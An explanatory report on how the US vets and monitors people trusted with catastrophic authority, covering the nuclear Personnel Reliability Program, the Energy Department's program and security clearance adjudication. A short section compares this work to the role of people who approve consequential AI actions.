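# Personnel reliability programs and the vetting of people entrusted with catastrophic authority

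## The problem of trusting a few people with catastrophic authority

A personnel reliability program is a set of rules by which a government decides who may handle its nuclear weapons, monitors those people while they serve, and removes them when it doubts their reliability. The American example is the Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program, or PRP. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025), it covers people who work with nuclear weapons, the systems that control them, or special nuclear material, and the Energy Department has a closely related program called the Human Reliability Program. The security clearance system, which is older and much larger, does a similar job for state secrets.

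Both systems exist because a state has to give some individuals catastrophic authority, meaning the power to cause or permit very large and irreversible harm by their own act or approval. These people may be few relative to the population but still numerous. *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986) gives a figure of about 120,000 people with access to American nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s.

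### What one person could do

In 1958 a US Air Force sergeant with a pistol locked himself in a building at Sculthorpe, an air base in Norfolk, England, and threatened to kill himself. The British air minister told the House of Commons that the sergeant surrendered after about eight hours and went straight to hospital (Hansard, *Incident, Sculthorpe*). The minister reported no injuries or damage and did not mention a bomb.

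*Defense Department Orders Precautions* reports that in November 1962 Pentagon officials publicly confirmed that a sergeant, a special weapons maintenance technician, had threatened in 1958 to fire his pistol at a nuclear weapon. This account deserves some caution because it comes from Realtime1960s, a blog that retells the news of the period. But Members of Parliament raised the same matter within days, and Hansard (1962) records them questioning the Prime Minister that December about a "mentally deranged master sergeant" at a Norfolk base who had threatened to explode an atom bomb.

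It is hard to say how much harm the man could have done. A warhead needs a series of input signals to arm and fire, and a bullet supplies none of them. But shock and fire can defeat safety features, and Elise Rowan notes in her chapter of Ahn, Davydov and colleagues' *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (2015) that the US standard for such accidents dates only from 1968. It requires that an accident have at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a premature nuclear detonation.

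Unlike a technician, who has access to a weapon but no authority to use it, a missile launch officer has both, so the designers of the launch system restricted what one officer could do. Abrams wrote in 1986 that four officers in two separate underground capsules each had to decide to launch before the missiles would fly, and that any other capsule could send a command to stop them. These safeguards kept a launch officer from starting a war alone, but he could still sleep through the order, refuse it, or sell what he knew.

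Other posts had looser controls. The navy's submarine missiles had no coded locks at the time, so a captain and several officers could have decided to launch without higher authority. The navy claimed that at least 30 of the crew would have to take part; others put the number lower. Abrams worried most about short-range weapons, such as artillery shells, depth charges and nuclear land mines. They do less damage, but he expected commanders in a crisis to release the codes early to avoid delay, which would have enabled many more people to use the weapons.

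### How an entrusted person fails

Abrams thought the slow loss of alertness and judgment among people who mean no harm was a far more significant danger than the madman at the console whom people commonly imagine.

That loss is called impairment, whether illness, drink, drugs or exhaustion causes it. People who work without sleep feel fatigue within 24 hours and can have visual hallucinations after 100 hours, which matters if missile crews work double shifts during a long alert. In 1980 the Defense Department surveyed more than 15,000 service members and found that 27 percent had used drugs in the previous month. That figure covers the whole military, not just its nuclear forces, and drug use fell afterwards. Ordinary medicine can also impair people. In May 1981 an aircraft crashed on the deck of the carrier *Nimitz* and killed 14 people. The pilot's blood held 6 to 11 times the normal level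 of an antihistamine, and naval investigators blamed his error on the drug and stress.

Malice is intended harm or betrayal. Rowan defines an unauthorized launch as a deliberate launch before any valid order, and reports no known close call of that type, though insiders have threatened the security of nuclear materials. Betrayal of secrets is better documented. John Walker, a navy petty officer in the PRP who served as a communications specialist on a missile submarine, led a ring that sold classified documents to the Soviet Union starting in 1968.

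In coercion or bribery, an outsider supplies the motive. A guard with gambling debts or a brother in a hostile country may have no wish to hurt anyone until somebody offers money or makes a threat. Bribery and malice can be hard to separate in practice (Walker was paid too), but an investigator checks for malice by looking for grievance or divided allegiance, and for vulnerability to bribery or coercion by looking for anything that gives an outsider leverage.

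People are negligent when they know, or ought to know, the safe procedure and do something else. Dumas (2001), in *Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High*, describes workers at a nuclear fuel plant near Tokyo who moved uranium in buckets, a method they should never have used. In September 1999 they put almost seven times the proper amount into a tank, and the resulting burst of radiation exposed 35 workers. Dumas also cites press reports from the late 1970s that guards at an army depot in Utah that stored nerve gas relieved their boredom by racing their vehicles, on average three times a night according to one source.

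Even people of good character make honest mistakes. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an American air base mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, fired at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At another base, a wiring flaw caused the alarm for nuclear war to sound instead, and the commander there stopped nuclear-armed fighters as they rolled down the runway. Many incidents fit more than one category. In 2007, air force crews loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber by mistake and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Rowan classifies this as human error, but the crews also broke protocol at both bases, and the weapons went unguarded for 36 hours.

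Rowan points to numerous launch officers who broke protocol during a warning of attack because they judged, correctly, that the warning was false. Reliability in this field therefore can't simply mean following the checklist, and a program that selected only for obedience might turn away the people whose judgment it most needs.

### Loyal, fit, competent

Vetters try to determine whether a person is loyal, fit and stable, and competent. Defense Department policy, as reproduced by the trade publication Inside Defense, limits the PRP to people who are "emotionally stable and physically capable" and who have shown "reliability and professional competence". A 1981 version that Abrams quotes also required "unswerving loyalty".

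The questions call for different evidence. Background investigators assess loyalty by checking records and talking to neighbors, employers and former spouses. Doctors and the supervisors who see someone every day judge fitness. Competence is the easiest to examine, because an instructor can set a task and watch the candidate do it. An examiner can infer little about the other questions from a good answer to one. Walker, who proved disloyal, was competent enough to run communications on a missile submarine.

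Vetting results also become outdated. Abrams cites two navy psychiatrists who wrote in 1963 that the most dangerous situations in their service had involved people who showed no sign of disturbance when they first took up sensitive duties. A model recruit at 20 may be a heavy drinker by 35. This is the main argument for monitoring people in the job as well as screening them before they start.

The proper scope of vetting has long been in dispute. In 1988 analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, asked whether personnel security should concentrate on espionage or also cover drinking, drugs and money troubles. They warned that a wider definition makes it harder to tell security work from ordinary personnel management. *Personnel Security*, a chapter of the 1997 report by the Moynihan Commission on government secrecy, took up their critique and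 criticized the later changes as modest.

### Locks and the second person

Vetting is one safeguard among several. Technical locks keep a weapon from arming unless someone enters a code, so a thief or rogue technician who has the weapon still needs the code. The two-person rule requires two qualified people to act together. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* quotes the air force's stated aim of preventing anyone working alone from making a mistake with a weapon or doing something unauthorized to it. In missile silos, the rule is built into the hardware, with two keys too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed.

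The two-person rule gives much less protection when the two officers' lapses are related. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each officer is unfit for duty one time in a thousand. If their lapses are independent, the chance that both are unfit at the same moment is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. In general, though, the joint chance is the chance that the first is unfit multiplied by the chance that the second is unfit *given that the first is*. Officers who work the same double shift or drink together do not fail independently. If the second is unfit half the time when the first is, the joint chance is 1/1,000 × 1/2, or one in two thousand, which is five hundred times as high.

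Dumas raises the related objection that groups can be less reliable than individuals under some conditions, partly because subordinates leave bad news out of their reports to superiors. A second person also doesn't help much when both people share the same wrong belief about what is happening, or when both want the same wrong thing.

Vetting and the two-person rule therefore depend on each other. Vetting lowers the chance that either partner is unsuitable, and the rule limits the damage when vetting misses someone. But if the same examiners clear both partners using the same methods, a blind spot in those methods may let through two unsuitable people instead of one.

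### Four terms for judging a screen

Any claim that vetting works comes down to a few measurements.

The base rate is the share of a screened population that would cause the harm in question. If 3 in 10,000 clearance holders would at some point sell secrets, the base rate of that offense is 3 in 10,000.

Sensitivity is the share of true offenders that a screen flags. A questionnaire that picks out 8 of 10 future thieves has a sensitivity of 80 percent.

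A false positive is someone the screen flags who would not have committed an offense, such as an airman who loses his post over an old bankruptcy but would have served twenty years without incident.

Predictive validity is how well a measure taken at selection forecasts later behavior. If the recruits who score worst on a temperament test at enlistment are also the ones later admitted to psychiatric wards, the test has some predictive validity for psychiatric illness.

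None of these is easy to observe for grave offenses. Calculating sensitivity requires knowing about the offenders the screen missed, and spies who are never caught don't appear in the data. False positives are just as hard to count, because nobody finds out what a rejected airman would have done.

### Three worries, three sets of rules

The American programs developed separately, each in response to a different fear. Since the Civil Service Act of 1883, the government had assessed applicants' suitability, meaning whether they had the character and fitness for efficient service. After the Second World War, it began to investigate federal employees' loyalty as well, under President Truman's Executive Order 9835 of 1947. In 1953, President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 required "complete and unswerving loyalty to the United States" of everyone in the departments and agencies.

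Clearances for secrets developed on top of this. Order 10450 never uses the word "clearance" or mentions classified information, so later laws and orders had to fill the gaps. The Atomic Energy Act, as amended in 1954, gave nuclear secrets their own classification system, and a 1960 order set standards for the employees of private contractors. By 1993 more than 3.2 million people held clearances. The Moynihan Commission found that the criteria for suitability and for security had become largely redundant, and that many of the officials involved understood the process poorly.

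Screening for nuclear reliability came last, and it began with concern about people's mental state more than their loyalty. In 1957 and 1958 the air force asked a committee of psychologists, psychiatrists and accident specialists about human fallibility and nuclear safeguards. Abrams reports that the committee said good screening might make an unauthorized launch less likely but could not make every act involving a nuclear weapon safe. The sergeant at Sculthorpe made his threat in 1958. In October of that year Fred Iklé of RAND wrote a memorandum proposing locks on the weapons themselves. Wellerstein and Kelly (2018), in *Ikle (RAND), “On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation”*, describe the memorandum as a key document in the history of nuclear safety. In November 1962 the Pentagon ordered strict screening in all the services, and officials confirmed the story of the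 sergeant. The rules that grew out of that screening are now in a Department of Defense manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), which the department amended as recently as 2022.

### The human approver of AI actions

A human approver is a person who must consent before an AI system may take a consequential action or before a company releases the system. Examples include an engineer who clicks "allow" when a software agent requests a change to the controls of a power network, and an executive who signs off on a new model that could help an attacker break into such networks.

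The comparison with nuclear personnel is based on a similarity between the jobs. In both cases an institution relies on a few people to stop or permit something that nobody can undo, and almost every day nothing goes wrong. Dumas observes that a drunk guard at a weapons store usually poses no problem, because usually nothing happens, but that no one can know in advance which night will matter. Abrams quotes an account of military communications staff who, bored in peacetime, often filed messages without reading them. An approver with two hundred requests in the queue may be tempted to do the same, and is also susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking.

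The jobs differ in a way that affects what vetting could do. A launch officer may serve a whole career without turning the key outside a drill, and if an order comes, he has to verify that it is genuine, not judge whether it is wise. An approver grants requests all day and has to judge each one on its merits, often from an explanation that the AI system itself wrote.

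## How the US nuclear Personnel Reliability Program works

The Department of Defense sets the standards for the Personnel Reliability Program in a short policy instruction, *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016). The department's 2015 manual turns those standards into procedures, and each military service then issues its own version. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) reprints the manual and marks the air force's additional requirements.

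The rules have changed little in recent years. The 2022 edition of the Department of Defense manual only updated references and office names. A commercial catalogue of standards still listed that edition as current in June 2026, and no revision from 2025 or 2026 seems to have appeared, though such catalogues can be out of date. Another entry in that catalogue, GlobalSpec's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016), marks the original instruction as inactive and lists a version from October 2019. The department also updated its wider policy on the safety and control of nuclear weapons with *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), which took effect that December.

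To see how these rules work, suppose the Air Force wants to send a technician it has never certified to a base where she will replace the warhead parts that wear out.

### Critical and controlled posts

Officials must classify a job before anyone vets the person who will fill it. Every PRP position is either critical or controlled, depending mainly on whether it gives the holder both access and technical knowledge.

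The department defines access and technical knowledge narrowly. Access is the opportunity to tamper with or modify a weapon, a critical part of a weapon system, or the codes and devices that control one. Technical knowledge is knowing how to deliberately do something to a weapon that normal monitoring could miss and that could arm, release, detonate or disable it without authorization.

Someone with both holds a critical post, and so does anyone who can directly or indirectly cause a weapon's launch. Someone with access alone holds a controlled post. So does an armed guard assigned to protect weapons, whether or not he could tamper with them. The Department of Defense lists dozens of examples, including these:

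| Job | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile crew member or bomber pilot | Critical | Can launch or use a weapon |
| Technician who replaces warhead parts | Critical | Access and technical knowledge |
| Officer who controls the codes that authenticate orders | Critical | Control of the means of release |
| Crane operator who moves weapons | Controlled | Access without technical knowledge |
| Guard posted inside the weapons area | Controlled | Armed, and assigned to protect weapons |
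| Clerk or cook in a nuclear unit | None | No access |

Under these definitions, a plumber who works a few feet from a warhead does not count as having access, as long as certified people are watching him and could recognize tampering or any other unauthorized act.

Certifying officials must keep the number of posts to the minimum the mission needs, and they review the list every year. Each extra post means another person to screen and then watch for years.

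### From nomination to certification

The Air Force starts screening the technician before she moves. Under Department of the Air Force rules, a central office normally reviews her records against the program's standards within 60 days of notice of the assignment. Without consulting the receiving commander, the office can reject enlisted people up to the grade of technical sergeant and officers up to captain. If she passes, her current base monitors her until she arrives at the new one. Staff at the new base then check what has happened since the first review.

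Her post is critical, so she must be eligible for a Top Secret clearance. A controlled post requires only Secret. The commander verifies the result of the background investigation and adjudication (the decision on her eligibility) rather than repeating them, but he can request a new investigation if serious allegations come up. In general, the investigation must have closed within the past five years. The air force also accepts recent enrollment in continuous vetting, a system of automated record checks, and collects a new security questionnaire every five years. People in certain command-and-control posts also face random polygraph examinations.

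Medical staff then review the candidate's health records. The clinician in charge, called the competent medical authority, decides which findings might affect her suitability. Federal privacy rules let the military use a service member's records for this purpose without her authorization, but civilians and contractors must authorize it. If the records don't contain enough information, the clinician evaluates her directly and brings in a mental health specialist "when indicated". A candidate with a full and unremarkable medical file could therefore start nuclear duty without ever speaking to a mental health specialist.

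The certifying official, usually the candidate's new commander, reviews her personnel file and any other information the base has about her conduct. The candidate also takes a drug test. The Department of the Air Force allows this test up to 30 duty days before or after certification, so she might already be working on weapons when she takes it. After that, every military member in the program takes a test each calendar year.

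The certifying official must then interview her personally, and may not combine the interview with the routine briefing for new arrivals. He explains the standards, why her reliability matters, and what she will have to report about herself and her colleagues. He must also decide whether she has the potential to do the technical work well. If he is satisfied on every count, he certifies her in writing. The certification ends when she transfers to a job outside the program.

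### When the investigation is unfinished

If a unit needs the technician before her new investigation is finished, the certifying official can grant interim certification, provided that the investigation is already open, she has passed the rest of the screening, and she holds a reasonably recent clearance. For a critical post, the Department of Defense accepts a Secret investigation from the last five years or a Top Secret one from the last ten. The Air Force has cut the ten-year limit to five and abolished interim certification for controlled posts, which the department still permits.

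Supervisors and the guards who control entry to the weapons area must know when a member's certification is only interim, and the entry lists and her access badge carry a mark to show it. Her unit may not pair her with another interim member in a two-person team.

The rule against pairing two people with unfinished investigations keeps them from being each other's only check. It doesn't address other weaknesses that partners can share, such as a drug habit.

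### What the commander looks for

Everyone in the program must meet four criteria. They must be dependable, alert and technically proficient; adapt to changing conditions, including emergencies; have good social adjustment, emotional stability, integrity, sound judgment and allegiance to the United States; and have "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". *DOD Instruction 5210.42* (Wellerstein and Kelly, 2018) lists the same four criteria from the 2017 version of the policy instruction.

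The requirement of a positive attitude is the hardest to interpret, because the department does not define it. A commander could use it to exclude a guard who is bored and resentful, but also an officer who has moral doubts about nuclear weapons or one who merely asks awkward questions. The department also lists "poor attitude or lack of motivation" as a warning sign under mental disorders, although an airman can dislike his job without being ill.

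To apply the criteria, the certifying official works through nine headings of concern, which the Department of Defense calls suitability factors:

- personal conduct, such as dishonesty or a pattern of breaking rules
- emotional, mental and personality disorders
- finances, including both unpaid debts and unexplained wealth
- criminal conduct
- drug misuse
- alcohol use disorder and alcohol-related incidents
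- sexual harassment and assault
- security violations
- misuse of information technology

Under each heading the department lists warning signs, followed by circumstances that may offset them. If the technician has fallen behind on her debts, that counts against her, because someone short of money may be tempted to commit a crime to get it. It counts for less if a divorce or medical emergency caused the debts, if she has sought counseling, or if she has begun to repay her creditors. Credible allegations of a crime count against her even if she was never charged, and an acquittal is only one of several mitigating circumstances. Cannabis use before she joined does not necessarily exclude her.

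According to ClearanceJobs, these headings resemble the guidelines for security clearances but leave out several of them, including allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities. Allegiance is still one of the PRP's four criteria. In practice, a commander has to rely heavily on the clearance system to judge loyalty, because the PRP headings are much better suited to judging whether someone is sober, solvent and stable.

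The decision rests on what the department calls "an overall common sense judgment", with no scores, weights or thresholds. This lets a commander treat a bankruptcy after a hospital stay differently from one after a run of gambling losses, a distinction a points system might miss. But two commanders can also disagree about the same record, and no standard is precise enough to show which of them is wrong.

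### Mandatory disqualification

For some conditions the rules leave no room for mitigation. The Department of Defense instruction requires the removal or rejection of anyone in these situations:

- a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder, followed by failure to take part in or complete the prescribed treatment
- involvement in the illegal trafficking, growing, processing, manufacture or sale of drugs, including cannabis products
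- use, at any time in the past, of a drug that could cause flashbacks
- a diagnosis of severe substance use disorder
- revocation of the person's security clearance
- loss of confidence by the certifying official in the person's reliability

The rule on flashbacks is the strictest of these. It would apply to a recruit who took LSD once at 17 and has been sober ever since. An alcoholic can return to nuclear duty after completing treatment, but the recruit has no condition to treat and so no similar way to become eligible. The concern is presumably that a flashback could occur on duty without warning, years after the drug was taken. The department does not state how likely that is, or how many otherwise suitable people the rule excludes.

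Loss of confidence differs from the other mandatory grounds for removal because it depends on the commander's judgment rather than on a recorded fact such as a revoked clearance. It lets him remove someone whom none of the specific rules cover, such as a technician whose behavior alarms everyone around her but fits no diagnosis. A commander could also use it to remove someone he simply disliked.

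The Department of the Air Force adds a seventh ground, a positive test for illegal drugs or for legal drugs taken without a prescription, if an investigation substantiates it. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that services may write procedures but may not create extra requirements.

The air force has struggled with the same problem on its bases. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked* reports that the service rewrote its manual so that individual bases would not need add-ons, and to clarify how commanders should judge fitness. By the service's count, the program covered 12,000 airmen in 2012 and took nearly 38,000 hours of work at base level.

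### Continuing evaluation

Once the technician starts work, continuing evaluation replaces the initial screening and covers her performance and her behavior on and off duty. The certifying official has to observe her frequently, and the department expects him to have enough personal contact with his people to judge them. He cannot see everything, so much of the information has to come from supervisors, medical staff, security offices, colleagues and the technician herself.

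Under Department of the Air Force rules, she must tell medical staff that she is in the program before they treat her. She must report any treatment that could affect her reliability, including mental health care and appointments by phone or video. If a doctor prescribes a sedative or a narcotic painkiller that could cloud her judgment, the certifying official must be told immediately and decide whether to take her off duty until she stops taking it. Even ordinary medicine can matter, as the *Nimitz* crash shows.

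She must also report colleagues whose behavior or circumstances might make them unreliable. If she fails to report such concerns about herself or them, that may count against her reliability.

A weakness of the duty to report is that the people who know most about a technician's drinking, usually the technician and her friends, also have the most reason to hide it. She will probably lose her duties for a while if she reports herself, but if she says nothing, she loses them only if somebody finds out. The department tries to reduce this incentive by declaring that removal is not a punishment, provides no basis for disciplinary action, and does not necessarily make anyone unsuitable for other work. This may not reassure a technician who has trained for years to work on warheads.

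Privacy creates a similar difficulty. A victim of sexual assault can report it confidentially, but she must still tell the medical authority about anything that could affect her work. The medical authority can then advise the commander to suspend her without revealing that she is a victim. For other kinds of trauma, such as a death in the family, the Department of Defense lets medical staff withhold the event but requires them to disclose the diagnosis and treatment that may affect reliability.

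The air force also has rules for periods when nobody can observe a person in the program. If the technician is away for more than 60 days, on leave or deployed somewhere without continuing evaluation, staff check her records for that period and the certifying official interviews her before she resumes nuclear duty. Most reservists come off PRP duties after 75 days without nuclear work or training, and return only after a similar check. These reviews will turn up an arrest or a new prescription, but will probably miss a drinking habit that left no record.

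### Suspension, decertification and return

If the police stop the technician for drunk driving, the certifying official must at least suspend her, because any alcohol-related incident requires it. Suspected suicidal behavior also leads to suspension until a mental health assessment is complete. In most other cases, he decides whether to suspend her. Others can recommend a suspension, but only he can order one.

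Suspension takes a person off nuclear duty without a finding that they are unreliable. It can last up to three months at first, and the certifying official can extend it in three-month steps to a total of one year. In the Air Force, the official must either return the person to duty or complete their decertification by the end of that year.

Decertification is the formal withdrawal of the technician's certification. If the certifying official concludes that she no longer meets the standards, he gives her the reasons in writing within 15 workdays. A reviewing official at a higher level then examines the case, and may ask the commander, the medical staff or the technician for more information. He has 15 workdays to notify her of his conclusion. If he approves the decertification, it goes on her permanent record, and if he rejects it, the air force destroys the case file.

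A service member's right to respond during a review depends on her branch. The manual allows the reviewing official to ask for her explanation but does not require it. ClearanceJobs reports that the army and navy let people submit written rebuttals, and that the navy also lets them appeal the reviewing official's decision. The air force permits only a request for reconsideration by higher authority.

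Someone removed from the program can return if the reason for her removal no longer exists. A certifying or reviewing official can request reinstatement, and in the air force she can also request it herself, but the head of the service or agency, or a delegate, makes the final decision. After a removal for alcohol use disorder, she must complete intensive treatment, comply strictly with an aftercare program for a year, and receive a favorable prognosis. She then goes through the initial screening again. Read literally, the general test is nearly impossible to meet for someone who has used a drug that can cause flashbacks, because past use can't be undone. The air force's test is slightly easier to meet, since it also allows reinstatement when the problem is "sufficiently mitigated".

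### Commanders decide, doctors advise

The Department of Defense makes the commander "exclusively accountable" for deciding who is fit for nuclear duty. Medical staff only make recommendations, so a psychiatrist who thinks a technician is dangerously unstable can urge the commander to suspend her but cannot suspend her himself.

This arrangement makes sense because the commander can combine medical advice with information that a doctor may never hear, such as a string of careless errors or a fight in the barracks. One person is also clearly responsible for the result. If doctors decided the medical questions, security officers the loyalty questions and supervisors the rest, each could assume that someone else had assessed the person as a whole.

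The commander can only weigh the information he receives. The medical authority alone decides which medical facts are relevant, so a doctor who misses a warning sign, or thinks it trivial, in effect makes the decision for the commander. Department of the Air Force rules let doctors describe a condition in general terms to protect privacy, as long as they pass on every factor that could affect suitability. A commander with no medical training may then have to judge from a vague description whether a technician is fit to work on warheads.

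The officer who judges whether the technician is reliable also has a conflict of interest, because he usually has to fill her post and complete the unit's work. If he is short of trained people, each suspension makes this harder. He may also be tempted to remove people too readily, since he could be blamed for a disaster caused by someone he kept. The air force forbids commanders to use the program as a "quality control tool" or to decertify people solely to avoid risk, which suggests that some are tempted to do so.

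The reviewing official examines every decertification, so he can stop a commander who is too harsh. No comparable review follows automatically when a commander keeps someone he should have removed. Inspectors evaluate how units run the program, but they do not reassess each person who stays. Reviewing every decertification protects people from arbitrary removal, but in a program meant to prevent catastrophe, the stronger check should arguably be on decisions to keep people.

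### The Energy Department's program

The Energy Department, which is responsible for building and dismantling warheads, runs its Human Reliability Program under a separate federal regulation, 10 CFR part 712. The most important difference for this comparison is that the Energy Department makes a psychological evaluation a regular part of certification, while the Defense Department relies on health records, a commander's interview and daily observation, and calls in a mental health specialist only if something suggests a need.

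A routine psychological evaluation reaches people who have never sought help and so have nothing in their medical files. The Defense Department's approach allows longer observation, so a supervisor who sees a technician every day for three years can notice a change that a psychologist would miss in an afternoon. Comparing the two sets of rules does not show which approach finds more of the people who would later become dangerous, because that depends on how well psychological measures predict behavior.

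### Who is outside the program

Some people who work around nuclear weapons are outside the PRP because another program covers them. The Department of the Air Force puts its security forces, who guard the weapons, in a separate program with different paperwork but essentially the same standards. The Defense Department also has to ensure that NATO allies whose personnel have access to American weapons run equivalent programs of their own.

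The program applies regardless of rank. Generals who would direct a missile launch from an airborne command post need certification at the critical level, and the air force's vice chief of staff is the certifying official for the heads of its major commands.

The program does not cover the president, who can order a nuclear strike on his own authority. The Department of Defense manual applies to the department's own organizations, and the president belongs to none of them. Nobody screens his health records for this duty, tests him for drugs, or suspends him when he is temporarily unfit. Unlike a technician who replaces parts in a warhead, he does not have to satisfy a commander that he is emotionally stable. The two-person rule does not apply to his decision either.

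It would be difficult to extend the program to the president, because every certification comes from a superior and the president has none. A general who could suspend the president from nuclear duty after losing confidence in him would hold a veto over an elected commander in chief. Many people would consider that a greater danger than an unfit president. The exemption still leaves a large gap, because the program's checks on launch crews help ensure that they will carry out a valid order, whatever the condition of the person who gave it.

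In 1973, Major Harold Hering, an air force officer training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force removed him from missile training, and the dispute ended his career. With the procedures he was learning, he could confirm that an order was authentic but had no way to judge the mental state of the person who sent it. Under today's criteria, a certifying official could treat Hering's question as evidence of sound judgment, which the program requires, or as the lack of a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty, which would disqualify him.

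## How security clearances are decided and then monitored

Before the technician can work on warheads, someone has to decide that she may see Top Secret information. Her commander relies heavily on that decision when he judges her loyalty.

The security clearance system covers far more people than the nuclear personnel reliability program does. About 4.5 million Americans held clearances in late 2014, according to *Assessing Continuous Evaluation Approaches for Insider Threats* (Luckey, Stebbins and colleagues, 2019), a RAND study sponsored by the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Both systems exempt the president, and the clearance system also exempts the vice president, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and other federal judges appointed by a president.

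### From sponsorship to appeal

A person can apply for a security clearance only if a government agency, or a contractor with classified work, sponsors them for a job that needs one. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests.

How deeply investigators check the answers depends on the tier of the investigation. Tier 3 supports a Confidential or Secret clearance, while Tier 5 supports Top Secret and access to certain intelligence that agencies restrict even further. The other tiers are for jobs without classified access. In 2018 the government charged about $433 for a Tier 3 investigation and $5,596 for Tier 5, which goes much deeper and includes interviews with neighbors, friends and colleagues.

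The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform, gives processing times for April to June 2026. Investigations took an average of 82 days for high-risk positions, which include Top Secret posts, and 57 days for moderate-risk ones, which include Secret posts. In its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), the council estimates that about 80 percent of people in federal vetting can start work sooner, on a preliminary decision based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. That estimate includes jobs without clearances, and only about half of agencies supplied data.

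Investigators collect the facts, and an adjudicator, who usually works for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), decides the case. The agency says in its fact sheet *Personnel Vetting* (2025) that it is responsible for 85 percent of federal clearance decisions. Software now handles some simpler vetting cases without a manual review, and 39 agencies were using it by mid-2026.

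An applicant who is denied a clearance can ask for a review. Executive Order 12968 sets the minimum procedure, which includes written reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal. Contractors' employees have a separate process under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), and a defense hearings office hears their cases. The agency still makes the final determination, and the rules for adjudicators give applicants no right they could enforce in court.

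### The thirteen guidelines

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets clearance policy. Since June 2017, adjudicators throughout the executive branch have applied its *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, also called Security Executive Agent Directive 4. Under each of 13 headings, the guidelines explain the concern, then list warning signs and circumstances that can mitigate them.

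| Guideline | Main concerns | What can mitigate them |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for espionage, sabotage, terrorism or violent overthrow of the government | Ignorance of a group's unlawful aims and a prompt break with it; brief involvement out of curiosity |
| B. Foreign influence | Relatives, friends, property or business abroad that could divide loyalties or give outsiders leverage | Casual contact; much stronger ties to the United States; prompt reporting |
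| C. Foreign preference | Serving another country's interests; hiding a foreign passport | Dual citizenship by birth or parentage alone; willingness to renounce it |
| D. Sexual behavior | Criminal, compulsive or indiscreet conduct, or conduct that invites blackmail | Long-past or adolescent conduct; no remaining leverage; treatment |
| E. Personal conduct | Lies or omissions during vetting; dishonesty; rule-breaking | Correcting a false answer before anyone confronts the person; bad legal advice |
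| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts or taxes, gambling, unexplained wealth | Causes beyond the person's control; a repayment plan; a lawful source of the money |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drunk driving, drunkenness at work, binge drinking, refusal of treatment | Completed treatment; a steady record of moderation or abstinence |
| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | Illegal drug use, misuse of medicines, a positive test | Time since last use; abstinence and a signed promise to continue it; treatment |
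| I. Psychological conditions | Conditions or behavior that impair judgment, with or without a diagnosis | Effective treatment; a favorable professional opinion; a temporary condition that has ended |
| J. Criminal conduct | Credible evidence of crime, even without charges; a pattern of minor offenses | Time, rehabilitation, past coercion, or no reliable evidence |
| K. Handling protected information | Leaks, improper storage, snooping, persistent carelessness | Poor training; an accidental breach that the person promptly reported |
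| L. Outside activities | Work for foreign interests, or publishing on defense matters, that conflicts with security duties | A finding of no conflict by security staff; giving up the activity when told to |
| M. Use of information technology | Unauthorized entry, downloads or changes to a computer system | An unintended error and prompt correction; minor misuse for efficiency; poor training |

ODNI assigns no weights to these concerns and cites no evidence of how well any of them predicts betrayal. It also concedes that there is no positive test for allegiance. Adjudicators can look for signs of disloyalty, but they can't distinguish a disloyal person who has shown none from a loyal one.

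Guideline E is especially important because the process depends on people giving truthful information about themselves. Refusing to cooperate or to answer truthfully normally leads to denial. ODNI bars adjudicators from drawing a negative inference from mental health counseling alone, or from acting against someone solely because an examiner thought a polygraph chart looked bad.

Most of the guidelines give recent conduct more weight than old conduct. The recruit who took LSD once at 17, and so could never join the nuclear program, might well qualify for a Top Secret clearance at 30.

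Congress removed some of this discretion in a 2008 law known as the Bond Amendment. Agencies may not grant or renew eligibility for a current unlawful drug user or an addict, and nobody can waive that ban. For the most restricted categories, including nuclear weapons data, the law also bars people who have served at least a year in prison for certain crimes, people with dishonorable discharges, and people whom a court or agency has found mentally incompetent. Agencies can waive these three bars in deserving cases.

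### The whole person and the rule on doubt

ODNI requires adjudicators to judge the whole person by weighing favorable and unfavorable information from the applicant's past and present, rather than by adding up a score across the guidelines. For any troubling conduct, the adjudicator considers how serious, frequent and recent it was, how old the applicant was at the time, whether they acted voluntarily, and why they did it. The adjudicator also considers whether the applicant has changed, whether they are likely to do it again, and whether anyone could use it to put pressure on them.

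A single problem can be enough to deny someone a clearance, and so can several smaller ones that together suggest poor judgment. The final decision must be an "overall common sense judgment". Commanders apply the same standard in the nuclear program, and it leaves as much room for disagreement in one setting as in the other.

ODNI instructs adjudicators that "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security". An adjudicator who has doubts must therefore refuse the clearance, whereas a criminal court must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt. The argument for this rule is that a mistaken approval could permanently expose secrets, while a mistaken denial usually means that one person loses a job. But denials can also harm the public, since an agency that turns away a good linguist may have no other.

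The rule also can't be applied literally, because no adjudicator can remove all doubt about another person's future, and everyone would be excluded. The mitigating conditions require only that bad conduct be unlikely to recur. The adjudicator therefore has to decide how much doubt is too much, and ODNI gives no threshold.

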